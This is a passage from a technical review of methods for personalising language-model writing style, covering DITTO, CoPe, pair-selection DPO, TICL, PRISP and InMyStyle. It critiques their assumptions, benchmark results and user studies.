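The assumption has better support in one respect when the user wrote the demonstration by editing a model's draft, because the user presumably prefers the edited email to the draft. But DITTO compares the edited email with samples from Mistral 7B, the model it trains, rather than with that draft, and the user never saw those samples.

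Editing also leaves some of the model's text in place. In the email about a mentorship application, the subject line is still GPT-4's "Request for Guidance on Research Mentorship Application Preparation". It no longer fits the message, and the participant may not have looked at it again, but DITTO treats it as part of the best possible email. If the model's samples have similar subject lines, the phrase appears in both the preferred and the rejected text, and DPO's opposing effects on its probability will roughly cancel. The initial SFT has no rejected text, so it makes the phrase more probable.

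### From averages to single pairs

Even if the user's texts are the best on average, some labels will be wrong. The derivation starts from $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]$, which allows a particular sample to beat a particular demonstration. Shaikh and colleagues concede this, but reply that the approach worked well in practice and is common in earlier work, including D-REX.

The share of wrong labels depends on how much the two sets of texts overlap in quality. Suppose the rewards of the user's texts and of the model's samples are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the user's average is higher by 1. A random sample then beats a random demonstration 24 per cent of the time. With ten samples per demonstration, the chance that at least one of them beats it is about 68 per cent. The labels become less reliable as the model improves. If training halves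 the gap between the averages, the share of wrong labels rises from 24 to 36 per cent.

A sample can be as good as the demonstration. For the film prompt, the model might write a chatty, baffled email about another film, and the participant might be just as happy to send it, but DITTO would still rank it below the participant's *Tenet* email. If the participant had supplied hundreds of emails for this prompt, such errors would eventually cancel out, because a model that wrote like the participant would produce each kind of email as often as the participant did. But the *Tenet* email is the only demonstration for this prompt, so the errors cannot cancel out, and the model may learn that an email about a recent film should be about *Tenet*.

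Shaikh and colleagues offer a further defence. The function $-\log\sigma$ is convex, so by Jensen's inequality

$$-\log \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y_w)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,y_l)]\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The left side is the loss for the weaker claim that one policy beats the other on average, and the right side is the loss on individual pairs. Minimising the loss on pairs therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss that the assumption justifies.

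The bound can be loose, though. Suppose a demonstration beats one sample by 4 and loses to another by 2. The average gap is 1, which gives a loss of 0.313 on the left. The two pairwise losses are 0.018 and 2.127, so the right side is 1.07. The loss is also much steeper for the second pair, which supplies 98 per cent of the combined slope. Jensen's inequality holds here, but it doesn't protect against wrong labels. Even if the model's implied reward had captured this user's taste perfectly, the next update would mostly teach the model to undervalue the sample that the user prefers.

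DITTO probably works despite this because many of the errors differ from one prompt to the next. If one demonstration is about a film and another is about a recipe, the updates on their subject matter have little in common. Habits such as slang and run-on sentences recur in most of the user's texts and appear in the preferred text of nearly every comparison. If so, DITTO should learn a person's style more reliably than what the person wants to say.

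### Whether each checkpoint beats the last

The intermodel pairs depend on each checkpoint earning more reward, on average, than the one before. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that their models usually improved because the reward-fitting and policy problems are both convex. These problems are convex in the reward and policy functions, but not in the network's weights, which are what training changes.

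The assumption fails more clearly in later rounds than in the small dip at the second. The published chart stops at four rounds, but the researchers report that running more than six eventually made results worse, probably because of overfitting. Intermodel pairs would then train the model to prefer its overfitted texts to its better earlier ones. The evidence of improvement in the early rounds is also indirect, because GPT-4 judged how closely the output resembled the author's other texts, while the assumption concerns how much the author would value it. Still, intermodel pairs make up only a tenth of each batch, so DITTO depends far less on this assumption than on the ranking of demonstrations above samples.

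### Which samples to reject

One way to reduce wrong labels is to choose the rejected text more carefully. *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (Bu, Jung and colleagues, 2025) proposes CoPe, which rejects the sample least like the user. CoPe starts with a task model, $\pi_{\text{task}}$, fine-tuned on other people's texts, and trains an adapter on the user's texts to get $\pi_{\text{user}}$. The task model then writes three answers to each of the user's old prompts. CoPe scores each answer by $\log \pi_{\text{user}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{task}}(y \mid x)$, rejects the one with the lowest score, and runs DPO with the user's text as the chosen answer.

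In the example with normal distributions, always rejecting the worst of three samples would cut the share of wrong labels from 24 to about 7 per cent, if the score ranks samples as the user would. But the score comes from the fine-tuned model, so if that model has learned the user's preferences wrongly, the choice of rejected texts will repeat the mistake. The sample least like the user's writing also tends to be one that the model already separates widely from the user's text, and DPO training on such pairs changes the model little.

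Bu and colleagues measured results with ROUGE, which counts the overlap between a generated text and the user's own. ROUGE-1 compares single words, and ROUGE-L compares the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. For scientific abstracts, the DPO step raised ROUGE-1 from 0.378 to 0.386 and ROUGE-L from 0.218 to 0.230. For news headlines, ROUGE-1 stayed at 0.203. CoPe also uses its score during generation, by favouring words that are more probable under the user's model than under the task model. With both this and the DPO step, ROUGE-1 on abstracts reached 0.392.

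These gains are modest, and they may come from DPO itself, because the researchers didn't compare their rule with picking one of the three samples at random. They also tested CoPe on the 100 users with the longest histories, who had written an average of about 1,300 abstracts or 270 headlines. A score trained on seven texts would be much less reliable.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, work out which pairs are worth training on. Let $q(y)$ be some measure of how well a text suits the user. They estimate how much one DPO step on a pair raises the average $q$ of the model's answers. To get a simple formula, they assume that the two texts pull the weights in nearly unrelated directions and with similar force, and that the policy is still close to the one that wrote the samples. The improvement is then approximately

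$$\delta f \approx C \beta\, \sigma(-z)\,\big(q(y_w) - q(y_l)\big),$$

where $z$ is the DPO margin and $C$ is a positive constant. If the rejected text is as good as the chosen one, the step achieves nothing, and if it is better, the step makes the model worse. A large difference in quality is also of little use if the model already separates the two texts. A pair with a quality gap of 0.1 and a margin of zero is worth about 3.5 times as much as one with a gap of 0.3 and a margin of 3. The derivation concerns pairs of model samples, so it applies only loosely to DITTO, where the chosen text usually comes from the user.

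Their method has the model write ten answers to each prompt and trains on the pair of these answers with the largest estimated improvement. It uses the user's own text only to compute $q$, an answer's ROUGE overlap with that text. This replaces DITTO's assumption with the assumption that an answer closer to the user's text is better than one further from it.

Jin and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with 50 users who had long histories. All the preference-training methods started from the same fine-tuned model. The scores are ROUGE-1:

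| Training pairs | Abstracts | Product reviews | Headlines | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the fine-tuned starting model) | 0.367 | 0.441 | 0.224 | 0.308 |
| User's text over a random sample | 0.249 | 0.327 | 0.164 | 0.332 |
| CoPe's sampling rule | 0.236 | 0.392 | 0.112 | 0.341 |
| Two samples, ranked by implied reward | 0.417 | 0.464 | 0.196 | 0.339 |
| Two samples, ranked by estimated improvement | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.264 | 0.386 |

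Ranking the user's text above a random sample made the model worse on three of the four tasks. Wrong labels cannot be the reason, since the user's text has a perfect ROUGE score by definition. The pairs may have been too easy, so that training mostly pushed the model away from its own samples without bringing it closer to the user. The training was also aggressive, with five epochs at a learning rate fifty times DITTO's. DITTO uses the same kind of pair, but with gentle updates and fresh samples, so this result raises a concern about the pairs but does not test DITTO itself.

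The size of the winning method's lead is also uncertain, because ROUGE was used both to select its training pairs and to score its output. The main comparison also used one model trained for all 50 users. When Jin and colleagues gave each user a separate adapter, the lead over plain SFT on abstracts was smaller, at 0.391 to 0.375. CoPe's rule scored 0.370 there, slightly below SFT, whereas Bu and colleagues had found a small gain. The two versions of CoPe may differ, since Jin and colleagues describe it as taking both texts in a pair from the model's samples, while in the original the chosen text is always the user's.

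Another option is to use other people's texts as the rejected ones. On the book reviews, doing this with other customers' reviews raised plain DPO's ROUGE-1 from 0.332 to 0.360. This makes sense, because another customer's review differs from the user's mainly in who wrote it, while a model's sample also differs in being machine-written. But the paper gives two scores, 0.339 and 0.365, for the same SFT baseline on this dataset, so a difference of 0.03 may not mean much.

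Taking both the chosen and the rejected text from the model works only if some of its samples already come close to what the user wants. Shaikh and colleagues had one author label 500 pairs of samples from the original Mistral 7B. DPO on those pairs never matched DITTO, which needed only four demonstrations by the same author. Even when the samples came from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations, 500 labels were not enough. Jin and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from a model they had fine-tuned on many texts. With only a handful of texts, the chosen text probably still has to be the user's own writing, at least until the model's samples begin to resemble it.

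## DITTO compared with prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples

Shaikh and colleagues compared DITTO with simpler ways of using the same seven texts by a user, such as putting them in a prompt or fine-tuning on them without further training. On a benchmark of existing writing, GPT-4 judged which output read more like the author. In a user study, people chose between emails that the methods had written for the participants' own tasks. DITTO came first in both. The models date from 2023 and 2024, which matters most for the results on prompting.

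### The benchmark

The benchmark has 20 authors. Ten are students from CMCC, who wrote about controversial topics such as drug laws, and ten are journalists whose articles come from CCAT, a collection from a Reuters news archive. The paper describes the student texts as emails and blog posts, although its sample task asks for an essay of about 500 words. Each author supplied seven texts for training and two or three for the final test. The test prompts were new, so reciting the training texts would not help much. For example, a model might train on a student's opinion of Denver's decision to legalise small amounts of marijuana and then have to write about whether the Catholic Church should change its ways.

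DITTO, SFT and SPIN all started from Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model, and trained an adapter for each author. SFT here means fine-tuning on the seven texts for longer than DITTO does in its opening stage. SPIN is the self-play method with a moving reference model. The researchers also prompted Mistral and the much stronger GPT-4 in two ways: few-shot, with all seven texts, and zero-shot, with only the task. As in the ablations, GPT-4 then compared the outputs in pairs and judged which was more like a held-out text by the author. On pairs of human texts, it picked the right author about 82 per cent of the time.

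The table gives each method's mean win rate against the other six, in per cent, with the lowest and highest author in brackets.

| Method | CMCC | CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO (Mistral) | 71.7 (58–82) | 82.5 (72–93) |
| SFT (Mistral) | 56.8 (18–86) | 73.9 (61–82) |
| SPIN (Mistral) | 51.6 (32–73) | 62.1 (52–82) |
| Few-shot Mistral | 46.9 (26–76) | 40.4 (32–56) |
| Few-shot GPT-4 | 63.9 (40–76) | 53.7 (44–65) |
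| Zero-shot Mistral | 27.3 (17–39) | 18.1 (13–29) |
| Zero-shot GPT-4 | 31.9 (19–43) | 19.4 (12–25) |

On CMCC, DITTO leads SFT by 14.9 points, SPIN by 20.1, few-shot Mistral by 24.8 and few-shot GPT-4 by 7.8. On CCAT, it leads SFT by 8.6 points, SPIN by 20.4, few-shot Mistral by 42.1 and few-shot GPT-4 by 28.8. Some leads quoted in the paper's text do not match its table. For example, the average lead over few-shot GPT-4 is 18 points in the introduction, which matches the table, but 27 in the results section.

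These are differences between averages, and two of the six opponents, the zero-shot prompts, are easy to beat. If the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the averages imply that DITTO would win about 58 per cent of direct comparisons with few-shot GPT-4 on CMCC and about 80 per cent on CCAT. It would win 60 to 65 per cent of comparisons with SFT on both.

Mistral offers the cleanest comparison of training with prompting, because the model is the same in both cases. SFT beats few-shot prompting by 9.9 points on CMCC and 33.5 on CCAT. But GPT-4 made better use of the examples in its prompt than Mistral did, by 17 points on CMCC and 13 on CCAT, so the value of prompting depends heavily on the model. Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, found that Claude 3 Sonnet with a plain few-shot prompt beat Mistral-based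 DITTO on both corpora. With GPT-4o as judge, they also found that DITTO's text was rated closer in style to an author's other writing than the author's real text was in 25 per cent of comparisons on CMCC and 10 per cent on CCAT. A rate of 50 per cent would mean the two were indistinguishable to the judge. The researchers had picked the authors whose style the judge recognised most reliably, which makes imitation harder. Still, DITTO's output was furthest from passing for the author's on the CCAT news articles, where DITTO had its highest win rate against other methods.

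A high win rate on CCAT doesn't mean the articles are accurate. One prompt gives the opening sentence of a report on two troubled Japanese banks. The journalist's article was about Hokkaido Takushoku Bank and Nippon Credit Bank. In the samples Shaikh and colleagues print, few-shot GPT-4 and SFT name other institutions, and DITTO makes up a quotation from a finance minister. No model could have reproduced the real story from one sentence, and the judge was asked only about similarity to the author's writing.

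### Differences between authors

DITTO had the highest win rate for nine of the ten journalists, and SPIN had it for the tenth. Results varied more among the students. DITTO was best for four and tied with SFT for a fifth, while few-shot GPT-4 was best for three, and few-shot Mistral and SFT were best for one each. DITTO's 7.8-point lead over few-shot GPT-4 on CMCC was the only one of its leads in the table that was not statistically significant. For a student who has access to GPT-4 and doesn't want to train a model, these results are only a weak reason to prefer DITTO.

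Two students account for more than half of DITTO's lead over SFT on CMCC. For these two, SFT won only 18 and 28 per cent of comparisons, worse than Mistral did without any examples, while DITTO won about 63 and 69 per cent. Across the other eight students, DITTO's lead averages 8.5 points, much the same as on the news articles. DITTO's lowest win rate for any author on either corpus was 58 per cent. Each student had only two or three test texts, so the individual figures are noisy, but the pattern suggests that DITTO's main advantage over SFT is that it fails less often.

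### The user study

GPT-4's similarity judgements don't show whether anyone would want the emails, so Shaikh and colleagues recruited 16 people through Twitter and paid them $30 an hour. Each participant chose four email-writing tasks, from GPT-4's suggestions or their own ideas. Two tasks served as training prompts, and the participant wrote or edited two demonstrations for each. The other two were kept for testing.

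Each of five methods then produced one email per test task. DITTO and SFT trained Mistral on the four demonstrations. GPT-4 wrote the other three emails: one with the demonstrations in its prompt, one zero-shot, and one from a prompt that the participant had written and refined by trial and error. The participant chose the email they preferred from each of the ten possible pairs, without knowing which method had produced which. With two test tasks and 16 participants, that made 320 choices.

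| Method | Win rate against the other four | Comparisons won, of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% | 88 |
| SFT | 55.5% | 71 |
| Few-shot GPT-4 | 51.6% | 66 |
| Self-written prompt, GPT-4 | 46.9% | 60 |
| Zero-shot GPT-4 | 27.3% | 35 |

DITTO leads SFT by 13.3 points, few-shot GPT-4 by 17.2 and the self-written prompts by 21.9. The paper reports all of DITTO's leads as significant, though its introduction again gives different figures. These results are better evidence for DITTO than the benchmark because each user judged emails generated for them, and because DITTO won with only four demonstrations and a model far weaker than GPT-4.

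The sample is small, though. Each win rate would have a standard error of about four points even if all 128 comparisons were independent, and they are not, because each email appears in four comparisons and each participant made 20 choices. The few-shot and self-written prompts differ by six comparisons, too few to support the researchers' view that users struggle to put their preferences into words. The 28-comparison gap between self-written prompts and DITTO supports that view better, but those two methods also used different models.

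The participants were also unusual in that many were PhD students who already knew how to prompt language models. They probably wrote better prompts than most people would, so DITTO's lead over self-written prompts might be larger among the general public. On the other hand, people who read a lot of model output may be quicker to notice and dislike stock phrases, while someone who is happy with GPT-4's usual email has less to gain from any of these methods. The tasks were all emails, so the study can't show whether people would want DITTO's help with a report or a speech.

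### Why prompting leaves the stock phrases in

Shaikh and colleagues compared word frequencies in the emails by GPT-4 and by DITTO. They used Fightin' Words, a statistical method that gives each word a log-odds ratio between two sets of texts and a z-score for how surprising that ratio is. The words most typical of few-shot GPT-4 were "appreciate", "greatly", "time", "understanding", "message", "effectively" and "trust". The odds of "appreciate" were about four times as high in GPT-4's emails as in DITTO's, and the odds of "message" were more than ten times as high.

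Most of the z-scores are between 2 and 3, and a test that covers a whole vocabulary will produce some scores of that size by chance. But several of the words here belong to the same few phrases. Even with the participant's own emails in the prompt, GPT-4 wrote that it hoped the message found the reader well and that it greatly appreciated the reader's time and understanding. It also wrote about trust and initiative to the participants' close collaborators.

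The examples in a prompt must counteract habits the model learned from pooled feedback. Suppose a model opens 90 per cent of its emails with a hope that the reader is well, which is odds of nine to one. If the user's examples cut those odds tenfold, the model still opens 47 per cent of its emails that way. Training against samples that contain the greeting can lower the odds further, though the greeting remained in DITTO's email about lentil bolognese.

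Telling the model not to produce GPT-like output doesn't seem to help. Adding that instruction lowered the few-shot win rates by four points. GPT-4 can also overdo the imitation. Asked to share a recipe with a friend, few-shot GPT-4 used more informal features at once than almost anyone would, writing in bursts of capitals about a "bomb-diggity" pasta dish that was "lip-smackingly DELISH". DITTO's email for the same prompt was chatty but much calmer.

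Newer models had a similar problem. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, to imitate more than 400 ordinary writers, using five texts by each. The models came fairly close in news and email, but often used a generic tone in blogs and forum posts.

Fine-tuning on much more text does seem to remove the clichés. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compares imitations of literary authors by prompted models and by fine-tuned GPT-4o. Expert readers' ratings of quality and of faithfulness to the author's style correlated at 0.64 for the prompted imitations and 0.39 for the fine-tuned ones. The paper attributes the difference to experts spotting clichés and purple prose in the prompted texts and rating them lower on both measures. But in a similar experiment, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*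 (2026), fine-tuning used 583 times as many tokens as prompting did, so neither result shows how well fine-tuning on seven emails would work.

### Why fine-tuning alone is erratic

SFT can remove stock phrases because it changes the weights. But it has no rejected texts to train against, and longer training brings the model closer to reproducing the seven texts word for word. Shaikh and colleagues found that SFT's output was sometimes long-winded or missed the author's quirks.

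Sample essays on the Denver marijuana decision show how the methods differ. The student takes a side, complains that police waste time on minor drug busts and calls one point "bone-crushingly important". DITTO's essay says "I absolutely support this decision" and also mentions police time. Few-shot GPT-4's essay describes the decision as worthy of thoughtful examination. The printed part of SFT's essay reads like a news report, with Denver as "The Mile High City". It lacks the student's vocabulary and gives no opinion, although the prompt asked how the writer felt.

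Overfitting is a plausible reason for SFT's two very poor results among the students, but the paper doesn't test this directly. The researchers also tuned the settings on only one author per corpus, so the settings may have suited some authors badly. Stopping training earlier for those two students might have helped. SFT was more consistent on the news articles, perhaps because one journalist's reports resemble each other more than one student's emails and essays do.

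SPIN did worse than SFT on both corpora, although it was meant to replace SFT. This fits the earlier finding that DITTO's performance drops most when its reference model is updated each round. SPIN also trains on rejected samples, so they alone don't explain DITTO's lead over SFT.

Training with DITTO on seven demonstrations took 15 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, compared with 2 minutes for SFT, while prompting requires no training. DITTO can also damage a model's other abilities. Mistral solved 31 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, but only 13 per cent after DITTO training on one student's texts. Some DITTO models refused to write code, replying that they did not know how. Switching off the adapter for coding requests restored the original score, and in this test Mistral itself could be used to determine when to switch it off. Few-shot prompting avoids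 the problem because the user can leave the examples out of such requests.

### Starting from a base model

Few-shot prompting and SFT did worse against DITTO with the base version of Mistral than with the instruction-tuned version, even though the base model has not been through the assistant training that might explain why the generic voice is so persistent. In Shaikh and colleagues' tests of the base model, few-shot prompting won 9.4 per cent of its comparisons with DITTO and SFT won 10.4 per cent.

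The researchers suspect that a handful of demonstrations can't teach a model both to follow instructions and to write like the user. This seems right for SFT, since *LIMA* used 1,000 examples to teach instruction following alone. The few-shot result may have a simpler explanation. The prompt ends with an instruction to respond in the same way as the samples, and a base model hasn't learned to follow instructions. It might have done better with a prompt that presented the texts as a series to continue. DITTO used the instruction-tuned model in this comparison, so the test doesn't show how well DITTO would work from a base model.

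### Demonstrations against labelled pairs

Instead of writing demonstrations, a user could read pairs of model outputs and label the better one in each. Using 500 such labels did not match DITTO with four demonstrations. One of the paper's authors provided both the labels and the demonstrations. Two of the demonstrations were the ice cream invitations, and the other two told students that there would be no seminar.

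The researchers attribute this to the original Mistral's samples, none of which resembled what the author would write. If both emails about ice cream are stiff and polite, the label only identifies the less bad one, and the model gets no example of anything like "ATTENTION!!! VERY URGENT!!" Labels worked better when Mistral had trained on the four demonstrations before writing the samples, but even then more than 500 labels would have been needed.

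A label also carries at most one bit of information, while every word of a demonstration is evidence of how the user writes. But comparing four demonstrations with 500 labels exaggerates the difference in effort, because choosing between two short emails is much quicker than writing one. If a label takes ten seconds and an email five minutes, the 500 labels take about 83 minutes and the four emails take 20. The demonstrations would still take less time, but by a factor of about four rather than 125.

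The experiment had one participant, who helped to invent DITTO, and the win rates came from 20 pairs of outputs, so their standard error is about 11 points. The result does support the claim that labels are a poor way to teach a model a voice it never produces by itself. But Shaikh and colleagues go too far when they call the result "especially damning" for methods that rely on samples from the original model, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model judges its own samples by written principles. Those methods mostly teach general conduct, and a model's ordinary samples may well include both good and bad examples of it.

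### How many demonstrations, and how similar

DITTO gets most of its benefit from the first few demonstrations. On CMCC, a second demonstration raised the win rate by 5 per cent relative to using one, and a third brought the total gain to 11.9 per cent. Using all seven brought it to 15.4 per cent, so the last four added less than one point each on average. If seven demonstrations give a win rate of about 70 per cent, as in the paper's ablations, one would give about 61 per cent.

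Adding examples to a prompt also seems to stop helping much after the first few. When the researchers varied the number of examples in GPT-4's prompt, the results tended to improve, though unevenly, and the win rate against DITTO stayed well under 50 per cent. Wang and colleagues also found that extra examples helped only a little. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports testing prompts with up to 20 excerpts per author and getting the best results with five. It suggests that further excerpts may add nothing new about the author's style, and that the prompt may become too long for the model to use well. If a user's first five examples don't produce the right voice, another five probably won't either.

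Which texts the user picks may matter more. Shaikh and colleagues had a language model rate the cohesiveness of each author's demonstrations from 1 to 5, and found a correlation of 0.42 between the ratings and DITTO's improvement over few-shot prompting. This makes sense if DITTO learns mainly from habits that recur across the chosen texts, because similar texts share more of them. But the correlation accounts for only about 18 per cent of the variation. With 20 authors it would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance, and with only the ten from CMCC it would fall well short.

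The researchers suggest grouping a user's texts by style and training a separate adapter on each group. Someone who writes jokes to friends and formal requests to faculty would have two adapters. Splitting seven texts leaves three or four for each, but judging by the figures above, DITTO would lose little performance, and the texts in each group would be more alike. Nobody has shown that the two smaller adapters would beat a single one trained on everything. The user, or a model acting for them, would also have to choose an adapter for each new email.

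## Prompts that learn from errors, and small adapters for each user

DITTO needs a model whose weights the user can change, but companies usually offer their best models only through their own servers. TICL (Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning), which Cho and colleagues tested against DITTO, avoids changing the weights by moving the trial and error into the prompt. Other researchers have kept training adapters, one group with ten items per user and others with hundreds of paragraphs or an author's complete works.

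### Trial and error inside the prompt

TICL starts from an ordinary few-shot prompt with seven texts by the user. It sets one text aside and has the model answer that text's prompt, with the others as examples. It then instructs the same model to compare its answer with the user's text on eight features (length, format, paragraph structure, sentence structure, punctuation, syntax, voice and diction) and to ignore content. The model returns a brief explanation of the differences, with suggested edits, and a judgment of whether the answer is consistent with the user's style.

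If the answer is inconsistent, TICL stores it and its explanation with the user's text. Later prompts show the user's text, labelled "Your Writing", then the failed answer, labelled as stylistically inconsistent, and then the explanation. If the answer is consistent, TICL discards it. In both cases, it then moves on to the next text. Cho and colleagues made four passes through the seven texts, so a finished prompt contains at most 28 failed answers, compared with 280 samples in a DITTO run. They add answers one at a time because, when they had all seven prompts answered first, several answers had the same faults.

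One CMCC prompt is about whether school officials invaded anyone's privacy when they prevented a shooting after reading a student's MySpace post. The student whose style the model is meant to match argues with blunt rhetorical questions and ends by thanking the reader for their time. With a few-shot prompt, GPT-4o writes "I hold the firm belief that they were not" and closes with "Thank you for your inquiry." With TICL, it calls the expectation of privacy "a bit ironic, don't you think?" and thanks the reader for hearing it out.

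A longer prompt is not always better, so every few steps TICL tests the growing prompt on two more texts by the user and keeps the best version. The method therefore needs nine texts in total.

DITTO labels every sample as worse than the user's text, even when it is just as good. TICL avoids this weakness by checking each sample, so it can drop one that is as good as the user's text. But the check covers only style, so nothing in TICL directly improves wish match.

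### The comparison with DITTO

The table gives each method's win rate against DITTO, in per cent. GPT-4o judged which text was closer in style to the author's other writing.

| Model and method | CMCC | CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 9.0 | 21.0 |
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 42.5 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4o, TICL | 53.0 | 82.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, zero-shot | 12.0 | 54.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, few-shot | 74.0 | 86.5 |
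| Claude 3 Sonnet, TICL | 79.5 | 91.5 |

TICL beats DITTO in an average of 76.6 per cent of comparisons across four results, which Cho and colleagues present as a win over the previous best method. But DITTO ran on Mistral 7B, probably a much smaller model than Claude or GPT-4o, which TICL used, so the results reflect differences in both model and method. On the student texts, Claude already beats DITTO 74 per cent of the time with a plain few-shot prompt, and TICL adds only 5.5 points. With GPT-4o it adds 10.5. A better estimate of the method's contribution is how often TICL would beat few-shot prompting on the same model. If the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the table implies a win rate between 58 and 63 per cent.

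The study did not run DITTO on a much larger model with open weights, which would be a more useful test than running TICL on Mistral. TICL needs a model that can handle a long prompt, so running it on Mistral would not settle the matter. In preliminary tests, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini kept imitating the examples labelled as bad.

GPT-4o's 53.0 per cent on CMCC comes from 400 comparisons. The standard error would be 2.5 points even if the comparisons were all independent, so GPT-4o with TICL and Mistral with DITTO are roughly level on these texts. This is a good result for DITTO because Mistral is the weaker model.

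The test may also favour TICL. The judge's instructions list the same eight features that TICL's explanations cover, and the judge compares each output with five of the author's training texts. DITTO had no such list. On the other hand, the researchers helped DITTO. The fine-tuned Mistral models tended to produce outputs that were repetitive or contained stray formatting markers, and the researchers discarded these and generated replacements, which a user would also have had to do.

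The news articles in CCAT are a poor basis for judging Claude. Without examples of the writer's work, Claude beat DITTO in 54 per cent of comparisons on CCAT but only 12 per cent on CMCC. Cho and colleagues suspect that some CCAT articles were in Claude's training data. Each CCAT prompt gives the first sentence of a real article, so a model that had seen the article might continue it from memory. The researchers therefore based most of their further analysis on CMCC.

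On CCAT, GPT-4o with a few-shot prompt won 76.5 per cent of comparisons with DITTO, whereas DITTO's original results imply a win rate of only about 20 per cent for few-shot GPT-4. The later test used a newer model, different instructions for the judge and a different selection of authors. We can't tell from the data which of these matters most, but a gap of more than 50 points makes it risky to compare win rates across the two studies.

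### What the explanations add

Cho and colleagues tested which parts of TICL matter by removing them one at a time on the student texts. The figures here are the percentage of comparisons in which the judge preferred the output to the author's real text.

| Version | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Full TICL | 31.0 | 54.5 |
| First answers written without examples | 28.5 | 52.0 |
| No explanations | 23.5 | 46.0 |
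| No selection of the best prompt | 22.5 | 54.0 |
| No failed answers or explanations (few-shot) | 21.0 | 43.5 |

Failed answers without explanations add 2.5 points to few-shot prompting for both models. Adding explanations gains another 7.5 points for GPT-4o and 8.5 for Claude, about three-quarters of the total gain. This makes sense because, without an explanation, the model has to work out what is wrong with a failed answer. DPO has the same difficulty when a whole email is labeled as rejected and the model keeps using its stock greeting, which an explanation can identify as a mistake.

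Each figure in the table comes from only 150 pairs of texts, with each pair shown in both orders, so a difference of 2.5 points could easily be due to chance. The effect of the explanations is larger and appears with both models, but it would be good to replicate it with more authors.

The paper calls explanations the most important part of TICL, but for GPT-4o, selecting the best prompt matters slightly more. Without this selection, GPT-4o loses nearly all the benefit of TICL, presumably because some later additions make the prompt worse. Claude loses only half a point. Depending on the model, a user who skipped the two validation texts might therefore get little from the method.

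A TICL prompt built for one model also works badly on another. GPT-4o scored 18.3 per cent with the prompt built for Claude, below its own few-shot result, and Claude scored 42.5 per cent with GPT-4o's. Each model did about as well when the other wrote the explanations, so the failed answers probably have to be the model's own, much as DITTO needs fresh samples from the policy it is training. If so, the user has to rebuild the prompt whenever the provider replaces the model.

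### An adapter from ten items

With only a few texts, an adapter has to learn both the task and the user. Park, Kim and Moon (2026), in *PRISP*, separate the two. They use a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, to turn a plain description of the task into an adapter $\Delta W = BA$. No examples of the task are necessary. They then insert a small square matrix $C$ for the user:

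$$\Delta W_{\text{user}} = B\,C\,A.$$

$C$ starts as the identity matrix, so the adapter initially behaves as before. Training makes one pass through the user's ten most recent items, updating $B$ and $C$ while $A$ stays frozen. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, this would leave 65,792 trainable parameters, about half as many as in an ordinary adapter, which should make the model less likely to overfit.

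The main experiments use Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on six tasks from LaMP, a benchmark for personalisation. PRISP's average score is 0.378, compared with 0.355 with an ordinary adapter for each user and 0.332 with the best prompting method. However, most of PRISP's lead comes from the three tasks in which the model chooses a label or a rating, such as how many stars a user gave a product.

PRISP has no such lead on the writing tasks. For headlines, its ROUGE-1 score of 0.138 equals that of the best prompting method. For titles of academic papers it scores 0.417, below both a prompt containing one relevant item from the user's history (0.434) and a version of the model with none of the user's data (0.435). For tweets it scores 0.420, against 0.447 and 0.441 for the same two alternatives. ROUGE counts shared words and may miss an improvement in style, but these results give little reason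 to train an adapter on ten titles or tweets.

The matrix $C$ doesn't seem to help with writing either. In an ablation on headlines without retrieved examples, training both $A$ and $B$ gave a ROUGE-1 of 0.136, against 0.131 for PRISP. PRISP's clear advantage was on movie tags.

Park and colleagues compare prompting and fine-tuning on the same model, which the test of TICL against DITTO does not. But they leave out preference training, so neither study compares all three methods on equal terms.

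### Rewriting a finished draft

An adapter can also edit existing text. *Small Is Enough* (Chakravorty, 2026) presents InMyStyle, a system that rewrites a paragraph written or polished by AI to bring it closer to one user's style. The input already contains the content, so the adapter only has to change how the paragraph reads.

To make training pairs, three small models paraphrase each of the user's paragraphs. The system makes some of these paraphrases sound more like AI, for example by replacing "use" with "utilize", and drops or garbles a few words in others. An adapter then learns to turn each paraphrase back into the original. The machine-written text is the input here, and training computes the loss only on the user's words, whereas DITTO uses machine-written text as rejected answers.

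Chakravorty tested this on one scientist's papers. The training set has 414 paragraphs with a reported average of about 290 words each, or about 120,000 words in total. That is far more than a handful of demonstrations, although the user didn't have to write anything new. Many of the papers have several authors, so the style is only partly the scientist's own.

The system was better at removing AI phrasing than at recovering the scientist's style. Five LLM judges rated how AI-written each text seemed, from 0 to 10. The paraphrases averaged 6.85, the rewritten versions 5.34 and the human originals 3.47, so rewriting closed about 45 per cent of the gap. These ratings come from only eight source paragraphs. A separate classifier, trained to distinguish the scientist's paragraphs from AI paraphrases, gave the rewritten versions a 0.51 to 0.53 probability of being the scientist's, which is close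 to even odds.

Models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters got almost the same overall score, which weighs style against preserving content. A small model may therefore be enough for this kind of editing. But the study didn't test the same models without an adapter, either alone or with the user's paragraphs in the prompt, so it can't show how much of the improvement required personal training.

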